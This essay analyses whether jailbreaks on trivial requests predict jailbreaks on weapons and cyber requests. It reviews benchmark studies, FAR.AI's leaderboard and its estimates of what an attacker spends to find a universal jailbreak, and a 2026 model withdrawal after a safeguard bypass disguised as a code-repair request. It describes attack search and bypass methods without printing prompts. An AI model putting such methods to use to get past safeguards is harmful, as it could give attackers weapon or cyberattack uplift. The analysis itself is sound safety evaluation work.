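Even with a perfect judge, the MLCommons table could not show whether trivial failures predict grave ones, because its figures are averages over eight models and prediction depends on which models fail at what. In an invented example, two hazards each have an average unsafe rate of 18 per cent across eight models. Four models might fail 36 per cent of the time on both hazards while the other four never fail. A model's failure on the first hazard would then indicate that it was weak on the second. The averages would be the same if four models failed 36 per cent of the time on only the first hazard and the other four failed at that rate on only the second, but a failure on the first would then indicate that the model was safe on the second.

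The results also differed greatly between small and large models. The three small models had a mean Resilience Gap of about 21 points. Since the mean for all eight was 7.57, the five large ones must have averaged roughly zero. Almost all of the net increase therefore came from the small models, which are poor stand-ins for systems that could give real help with a weapon.

A test across harm categories needs each model's unsafe rate for each hazard under the same attacks, with judge error measured separately for each hazard. MLCommons has the rates but withholds them because it does not want to publish such sensitive results without proper margins of error. Even with those rates, eight models would be too few to settle the question, since a correlation of 0.7 across eight models has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

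### Correlations across models

Studies that cover more models give a better estimate, though mostly for requests made without a jailbreak. The most relevant, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses results for 81 open and closed models on HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests. The 398 usable requests include 56 on chemical or biological harm, 67 on cybercrime and 25 on harassment. About half of the 398 are direct requests, and the rest embed the request in a longer scenario or ask for copyrighted text.

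Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which requests. They fitted statistical models like those examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty, then tested how well each predicted answers not used in the fitting. The best statistical model with one tendency had a prediction error of 0.322, while one with a separate tendency for each of seven harm domains had an error of 0.255. One tendency is therefore too few, but the domains were still related, with correlations often between about 0.65 and 0.85 when copyright is left out. Copyright correlated with the other domains at only 0.34 to 0.64, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on what the model has memorised.

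These correlations can be turned into the kind of probability that Bayes' rule needs. Call a model weak in a domain if it is worse than the median model there. If the two tendencies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the probability that a model weak in one domain is also weak in the other is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For correlations of 0.65 and 0.85, this gives 73 and 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model the observer knows nothing about. The likelihood ratios are about 2.6 and 4.7. On plain requests, then, a model's weakness on harassment is moderate evidence of weakness on chemical and biological harm. However, this evidence comes from the model's failure rate, and a single screenshot provides much less information.

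How testers ask seems to matter about as much as the topic. Stewart and colleagues also sorted the requests into three groups (direct, embedded in a scenario, and copyright). These groups predicted the answers with an error of 0.258, almost as well as the seven domains did. Direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, within the range for different harm domains.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the common tendency might be general caution. It compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models and three factors explained 77 per cent. The factor it calls refusal strictness links HarmBench to SORRY-Bench, another broad set of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, at about −0.7, with a test of whether models answer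 harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that does well across harm categories may thus be cautious about everything, including requests it should answer. Such caution would produce correlations between results on harassment and chemical weapons requests even if the model were no better than others at recognising harm, and a jailbreak might overcome it.

Other comparisons find less in common between safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as testing refusal often ranked models quite differently, with correlations frequently near zero or negative. Benchmarks of the same capability agreed much more consistently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looked for a common safety factor in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and did not find enough evidence for one. It included only 18 models,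 so it could easily have missed a moderate factor. The disagreement between refusal benchmarks is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that some of the correlation within HarmBench may come from features that its requests share, such as their wording and their judges.

### From plain requests to jailbreaks

Pal's results suggest that jailbreaks usually don't disrupt these relationships, as they could if they defeated models that are strong on plain requests and failed against weak ones. The rank correlation between models' rates of harmful answers with and without jailbreaks was 0.96. The jailbreaks multiplied each model's odds of giving a harmful answer by about 6 to 18, which raised every model's rate but barely changed their order. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, went from 1.8 to 12.6 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B from 11.8 to 70.8 per cent. Pal's requests covered harassment and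 material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects, but the correlation is for all subjects combined. With 80 requests per category, the margin of error for a single model can reach 11 percentage points either way, which is wide for comparing categories.

Helm and colleagues come closest to testing the prediction directly. Their 2,622 prompts covered eleven harmful categories and one harmless one, and the harmful prompts came from a collection of jailbreak attempts. For each model, they took its answers to 70 prompts from one category, converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning, and found the five models with the most similar answers. They then used those five models' success rates in a different category to predict the model's own. Answers to adult-content prompts predicted the other categories best, and answers about cybercrime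 predicted them worst. Adult content is close to the trivial end of the scale, so this result seems to support using everyday failures as an indicator.

The harmless prompts predicted jailbreak success about as well as a typical harmful category did, so the method evidently detects what kind of model is answering, even when no safeguard fails. Its predictions were usually better than a guess based on the average for the same developer's other models, so the answers contain information beyond the developer's identity. Still, the finding concerns the whole pattern of a model's answers, which contains much more information than a single obscene output. The study also had no separate category for mass-casualty weapons. The nearest were drug manufacturing and a broad violence category that included weapons and explosives.

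In practice, someone who hears about a jailbreak usually knows which model it was, and often has benchmark results for it. This matters because the collections above range from old or tiny models to recent leading ones. Much of the correlation between categories comes from those general differences in quality, which the observer already knows about. To see the effect, suppose that weakness on harassment and weakness on chemical weapons correlate at 0.75, and that each correlates at 0.8 with the model's published safety score. The 0.8 is invented. The correlation that remains among models with the same score is

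$$\frac{0.75 - 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.31$$

By the earlier formula, a model that does worse on harassment than its score suggests would also do worse than expected on chemical weapons about 60 per cent of the time. Without accounting for the score, the figure would be 77 per cent.

After allowing for models' general quality, the remaining differences in their vulnerability seem to depend on the developer. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 630 questions about 76 types of crime, grouped by whether the victim was a person, property, society or an animal. The weakest open models, such as Mistral-7B, were broadly vulnerable, while the strongest, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B, resisted attacks in all four groups. Models between these extremes had different weak spots, and Google's Gemini models did worst on property crimes under most attacks. The most persistent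 attacks brought every Gemini and GPT model close to the maximum harmfulness score in all four groups, with one exception. These similar scores provide little evidence about whether defences are shared, because an attack strong enough to defeat several separate defences would produce the same result.

Stewart and colleagues found slight signs of the same thing in cybercrime, a serious domain. After they matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their overall tendency to refuse cybercrime requests, the two companies' models still differed on a few of those requests. They did not differ on any of the chemical and biological requests, although the matching can hide real differences between developers. Closed systems may show larger differences between domains when a developer protects one domain in particular. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks on Fable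 5.1 succeeded 12.6 per cent of the time on ethical and social harms, but attacks on cybersecurity succeeded no more than 1.2 per cent of the time against either Fable model.

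## Tests on deployed frontier systems in the gravest domains

Companies that run their own models can put extra defences around the domains they fear most, which publishers of open-weight models cannot do. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026, Timm and colleagues put the same requests and jailbreaks to four companies' leading models: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers sent each request through the interface that the company sells to programmers, so it had to get past the company's filters as well as the model's own refusals.

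### How the leaderboard works

The researchers assembled 360 requests, 72 for each domain. Half ask for specific technical content that would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but make the harmful aim obvious.

The 1,500 candidate jailbreaks combined known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

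Trying every candidate on every request and every model would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers screened the candidates in three stages. For each model and domain, they first tried a candidate on eight requests. If it got harmful answers to at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted it as universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent). The screen probably lost few good candidates, because one with a true success rate of 75 per cent has a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage.

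An automated grader scored each answer for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests. When people labelled 600 answers by hand, the grader turned out to have wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. False alarms make the MLCommons results harder to interpret, but they matter little here, because a few of them could not give a useless technique 54 successes out of 72. Missed harmful answers are a bigger problem, especially in biology.

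Random search found 63 jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert tester did much better than random search against the two weaker systems, with 385 of 500 candidates universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but no better against the two stronger systems.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They imagine someone who works through the candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops those that succeed on fewer than half. The attacker then tests each survivor on more requests, up to 103 in all, and stops at the first that passes the 75 per cent bar. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

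$$\text{cost} = c\times\left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

Here c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the company charges. The bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate, where s is the share of candidates that survive the screen. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number the researchers would expect to pass both the screen and the longer test, so N/W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try. R corrects for near-duplicates.

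As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of the candidates survive the screen. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If 20 candidates in 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries about 50 and spends about $44. Correcting for near-duplicates by a factor of 2 raises the estimate to $88.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. An attacker who wants a reusable tool has to distinguish a technique that works 85 per cent of the time from one that only just reaches 75 per cent. With 103 tests, the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the better technique and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the borderline one.

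The correction R is 1 when the successful jailbreaks share nothing distinctive, and it grows as they become more alike. If ten equally good jailbreaks each had the same number of distinguishing techniques, and any two shared half of them, R would be 4. The correction treats ten versions of one idea as little more than one weakness, which makes sense for an attacker whose own collection might lack that idea. But for an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool, the resemblance doesn't affect how soon the first success comes, so the correction overstates that attacker's costs.

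If no candidate succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers replace W with 3, using a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a share p of all possible candidates would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones include no success is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so a higher share would be hard to reconcile with 1,000 failures. At 0.3 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The researchers' figure of "over $14,200" is the estimated cost of a search on that scale. The true cost could be much higher, and if no such jailbreak exists, the search would fail however much the attacker spent.

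The bound applies to the average cost of this kind of search, so an attacker who is lucky or has better methods could spend less. The bound is also the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5's biological defences are stronger than Grok 4.5's.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains was $925 for an attacker who skipped the screen and $122 for one who screened on three requests. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting. All the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and count only the price of using the model, not the cost of lost accounts.

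FAR.AI calculates its headline prices, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, more simply, by dividing the money spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By this measure, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24 according to the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). By the longer formula, cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains in which Grok failed. Small differences between those four domains therefore deserve little weight, but biology clearly differs from the other domains.

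### Biology held where chemistry failed

The costs below come from the longer formula. Each blocked share is the fraction of requests without a jailbreak that the company's systems rejected before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% |
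| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break on chemical weapons, yet neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biological requests. The estimated cost of breaking it was at least 139 times as high in biology as in chemistry. Gemini's results were split in the same way. For these two systems, failure on chemical requests did not predict failure on biological ones.

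Ten of the expert's candidates were universal in biology against the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. The number of universal candidates in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Someone who judged Grok's safeguards by its chemical or cyber jailbreaks would have missed the improvement in biology.

Judging by the blocked shares, the reason seems to be that both companies put a filter in front of the model that rejects most biological requests and very few others. If a filter rejects 82 per cent of requests however the attacker words them, no jailbreak can succeed on 75 per cent, even if the model would answer everything.

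Grok's chemical results show that a filter is not enough by itself. Its systems rejected 39 per cent of plain chemical requests, which would have capped any jailbreak at 61 per cent if the filter had held. Some jailbreaks reached 75 per cent, so they must have got more than a third of the normally blocked requests through. A domain with few early rejections may still have a separate defence, because some defences act later, while the model is writing its answer. OpenAI's systems rejected only about 1 per cent of plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol early, but no chemical jailbreak of that model was universal.

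Outside biology, failures were correlated across domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini failed in all four of the other domains, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in none. Among these models, weakness on explosives therefore predicted weakness on cyberattacks. One would expect this if the weaker systems use mostly the same defences in all four domains.

The data are compatible with a strong link between failure in other domains and failure in biology, a weak link or none. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had no universal jailbreaks in any domain. In total, four of the seven models failed in no domain and three failed somewhere outside biology. One of those three, Grok 4.3, was also the only model that failed in biology. If the biology failure had fallen on one of the seven models at random, there would have been a 43 per cent chance of it being one of those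 three.

The study reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between how well random candidates and the expert's candidates did across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. Both did best on the same combinations, which means that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The correlation does not show a link between domains, because it would be just as high if every domain had its own separate defence.

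Most of the universal jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one domain, while the expert's were much more likely to work in three or more. A jailbreak that someone stumbled on may therefore be weaker evidence about other domains than one that a skilled attacker built, even when both produce the same first answer. Reports of everyday jailbreaks rarely make clear which kind they describe.

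### How firm is the biological result?

The grader was least reliable in biology, where it missed a third of the answers that people judged harmful, compared with 11 per cent in cyber. If its misses in biology were independent, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biological requests would have only about an 8 per cent chance of reaching the 54 recorded successes needed to pass. An equally effective jailbreak in cyber would almost certainly pass.

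The effect on the results must have been smaller than this, because ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 passed in biology under the same grader. The miss rate was also estimated from only 60 answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 23 to 46 per cent. Still, some techniques that count as failures in biology might have counted as universal in another domain. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not change the comparison between models, which seems right. The comparison between domains is less secure, though the high share of biological requests that the filters rejected independently supports it.

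The requests may also differ between domains. The outside experts agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests, because many of the procedures also have industrial or educational uses. Those uses could make the requests easier to pass off as legitimate. But when the researchers asked each model to classify the requests, the models either labelled as harmful or blocked nearly all of them in every domain.

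A system with no universal jailbreak can still give harmful answers. When the researchers repeated each plain request ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, including one in biology. No technique in the study reliably bypassed Grok's biological safeguards, but a screenshot of that biology answer would have looked like proof that they had collapsed.

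Rohin Shah, who directs advanced AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, responded that the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks vary in severity. The objection has some merit, since the grader checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. It does less to explain why hundreds of jailbreaks worked on Gemini when none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for the same requests.

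### From an even picture to an uneven one

Biology's separate position may be fairly new. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, tested ten commercial models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests. They used 200 requests of their own, 50 for each domain, and 180 from an existing benchmark. They submitted each request plainly and then with two kinds of attack, one stronger.

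On the researchers' own requests, the median success rate across the ten models rose from 33.8 per cent without an attack to 86 per cent with the stronger attack. The medians by domain were 71.3 per cent for chemical weapons, 65.7 for biological, 58.2 for radiological and 55.1 for nuclear.

The kind of help requested affected success rates more than the type of weapon did. Requests to enhance a dangerous material succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for requests for guidance on making one. Success rates differed even more between models. They were 2 to 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4, depending on the attack, and 89 to 96 per cent for Mistral Small.

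The study doesn't prove that the gap between biology and chemistry opened later. Kumar and colleagues counted single unsafe answers, a much lower threshold than FAR.AI's, and a median over ten models can hide a few with strong defences against biological misuse. Anthropic had already added its constitutional classifiers to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. But if other companies added similar safeguards over the following year, mainly for biology, the results would look much like FAR.AI's table.

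Neither study included trivial requests, so neither measured whether a jailbreak that gets a model to swear also gets it to help with a weapon. FAR.AI's researchers draw conclusions about less-defended domains from results in grave ones, but not the reverse.

The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to making the comparison. Its testers measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reports that, for one model, they needed about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

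The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on biological requests to the earlier model. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A weakly defended model's safeguards would presumably fail at least as fast on ordinary requests as on biological ones. Seeing only that a model's ordinary safeguards had failed in ten minutes would therefore not have shown whether its biological safeguards would last ten minutes or several hours. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to one.

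These times come from a small number of models and one expert team, and Davies calls them a rough measure. The "other harmful categories" may also include some serious ones, so the comparison is not strictly between trivial and grave harms. Still, a thirtyfold difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The institute attributes the unevenness partly to safeguards built for a single category of misuse. It adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because the company can block more requests without annoying honest customers. If so, the gap in protection between trivial and grave requests could persist even if companies get better at building safeguards, because few people want a model that refuses trivial requests such as rude jokes.

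### Adaptive attacks and the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. A system meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable combination of the common jailbreaks reliably obtains operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer could meet it with defences that its competitors have already publicly described and deployed. The recommended defences include independent filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals.

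The standard is designed only to identify systems that are easy to break, so a system that passes may still be insecure. The main reason is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a system and adjusts the jailbreak based on its responses. These attacks are more powerful against well-defended systems, but running them on every candidate and request would have cost too much.

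The omission matters a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before release. But the UK institute's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites the same document. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

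Five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the most recent universal jailbreak of an advanced model had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard. The two results are compatible, since a system can resist 1,500 fixed attacks and still fail against a patient attacker who learns from each refusal.

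OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than isolated ones for the same reason as Davies. It estimates that an attacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model to get significant help with a cyberattack, and that having to find a new jailbreak for each exchange would quickly increase the effort required.

The system card also shows how a company can strengthen safeguards in a grave domain without changing what everyday users see. When OpenAI tested the models without their other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Its trained refusals were slightly worse on severe biological requests, with safe responses in 94.3 per cent of cases, down from 95.8. OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it writes an answer in a sensitive domain, and can pause the answer while another system checks it. OpenAI also trains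 the model's biological refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Someone who tracked only jailbreaks for insults or profanity would mostly have seen the model's own resistance, which had barely changed.

The cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol are also a reason to be cautious about the biological results for Grok and Gemini. OpenAI's systems rejected about 88 per cent of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests before the model began to answer, but determined testers still found ways past them. Grok 4.5's systems rejected 82 per cent of the biological requests, but FAR.AI did not try an adaptive attack on those systems.

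## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report that researchers at Amazon had got past some of its cyber safeguards. According to CNAS, this was the first time officials had used export controls to restrict an AI model. The public accounts of what the researchers obtained describe fairly ordinary security work. If those accounts are right, the output can't have justified the order by itself, so officials must have been worried about what else the model might do for an attacker.

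### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and put much stronger safeguards on Fable 5, the public version.

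Amazon is a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies.

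The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. The formal order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

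On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### What the researchers obtained

Amazon has said very little in public. A spokesperson told several news outlets that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions." Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request.

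Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that such scripts could be developed into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. She added that the researchers' report discussed no new flaws in real software.

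Anthropic's description of the demonstration became slightly more serious over time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the demonstration had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities." On June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

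Exploit code is more worrying than a list of flaws, but it still falls well short of what made Mythos notable. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos could find several flaws and link them into an attack without human help, and that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock this ability.

### The government, Anthropic and Moussouris

Many of the officials' complaints were about how Anthropic behaved. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of responding recklessly to the problem. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company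 had ever refused to fix anything.

Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sources who spoke to Axios made the weaker claim that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat. The difference matters because the stronger claim, if true, would make this a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain. Moussouris's account of the report supports neither claim.

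Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. According to Politico, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Amodei argued to officials on June 12 that a specific bypass did not pose the same risk as a broader jailbreak that would remove all the safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." In its statement that evening, Anthropic warned that recalling every company's models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

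Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. People who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and in her view Fable 5 had simply done that work. The dispute is partly about words. Fable 5 had refused one request and then revealed similar information in response to another, which is a jailbreak by the usual definition, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. More importantly, Moussouris argues that Anthropic should not want to block such output, because defenders need it every day. But the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so, as Kahn notes, an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

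### What the weaker models settled

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic lists succeeded at the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

These retests show that an attacker with the same answers Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 would have gained nothing that other available models could not supply. Those models remained available after Fable 5 was withdrawn. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

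The retests do not show how much of Fable 5's capability the technique could unlock. Haiku 4.5 could also do the exploit task, so Fable 5 could have succeeded on it whether the jailbreak unlocked only Haiku-level help or everything Fable 5 can do.

To measure the technique's reach, testers would have to try it on tasks that weaker models fail, such as finding unknown flaws in heavily inspected software or linking several flaws into a working attack. Mythos 5 would be a natural comparison because it has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards. The officials' stronger claim would be right if the jailbroken Fable 5 did nearly as well as Mythos 5, but the bypass would look as minor as Anthropic said if the jailbroken model did no better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the retests it describes cover only the tasks in Amazon's report.

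CNAS proposed a standing government process that would include both checks. Officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants to see how far it extends, and try it on models from across the industry to help determine whether the output provides uplift. Neither check seems feasible within a 90-minute deadline.

Other tests of Fable 5 give mixed evidence about how far a bypass might extend. According to Anthropic's model card, cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. An official could reasonably have feared that Amazon's technique would develop in the same way. But Anthropic says that testers had found no universal jailbreak before release, so the institute's technique presumably still worked on only a limited range of requests.

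Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after Anthropic's fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a simple workaround had opened all of the model's cyber abilities, though it would be better evidence if CAISI had published the assessment itself.

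### What the bypass implied about worse requests

How much the bypass should have worried officials depends on how often minor bypasses occur on systems whose core protections hold. Let G now mean that an attacker with moderate effort could obtain Fable 5's most dangerous cyber abilities, and suppose that an official gave this a 5 per cent probability before hearing from Amazon. If G were true, somebody would very likely report at least a minor bypass within days, say with probability 0.95. Anthropic had made the safety margin unusually large, which gave testers plenty of harmless but forbidden material to reach. A minor bypass was therefore likely even if G were false, say with probability 0.80. The odds become

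$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 0.063$$

which is a probability of about 5.9 per cent. An official who believed that strong safeguards rarely have any gaps might use 0.10 instead of 0.80, and would end up at 33 per cent. All these figures are invented, but the second official's reasoning resembles the position in press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, according to which the government wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told reporters that no known method can provide this. If they are right, the first calculation is closer to the truth, and Amazon's report should have changed the estimate only slightly.

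Amazon's report adds little to the argument that even a small probability is intolerable when the possible harm is so large. An official who finds 5.9 per cent intolerable would probably object to 5 per cent as well, so this is an argument against releasing Fable 5 in the first place.

Some officials seem to have been worried mainly about the model's abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This partly answers Anthropic's objection that the government's standard would halt all new releases, since the standard would apply only to the most capable models. It also makes the retests on weaker models less relevant, because the official was concerned about abilities that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block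 and that weaker models lack.

The scope of the order also fits this explanation, because it covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need Amazon's technique to get help with cybersecurity. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had added Mythos partners, and officials suspected one of the new partners, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China.

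Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a similar explanation in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

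If Kessler's account is complete, the case is a weaker example of a government inferring catastrophic risk from a minor jailbreak than the news coverage suggested. The jailbreak may have affected when officials acted more than whether they were worried. Still, the jailbreak is central to Sacks's account, and according to Herrera and Nolan, the administration's first demand was that Anthropic fix it or remove the models.

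Even thezvi, a strong critic of the order, conceded at the time that the bypass might have meant the risk of other dangers was too high, and thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline when officials asked. There is a reasonable case for a short pause on those grounds, since it would have given testers time to try the technique on harder tasks and been much less disruptive than an open-ended ban.

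### The fix and its cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The company says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Because the classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, it may well stop close variants too. The 99 per cent figure covers only the reported technique, however, and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new kind of attack.

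The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The AI company Mercor measured the effect on its own software engineering test in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The restored model solves 54.8 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, solves 45.3 per cent, so Fable 5's lead over it has roughly halved. Fable 5's results on other professional work hardly changed.

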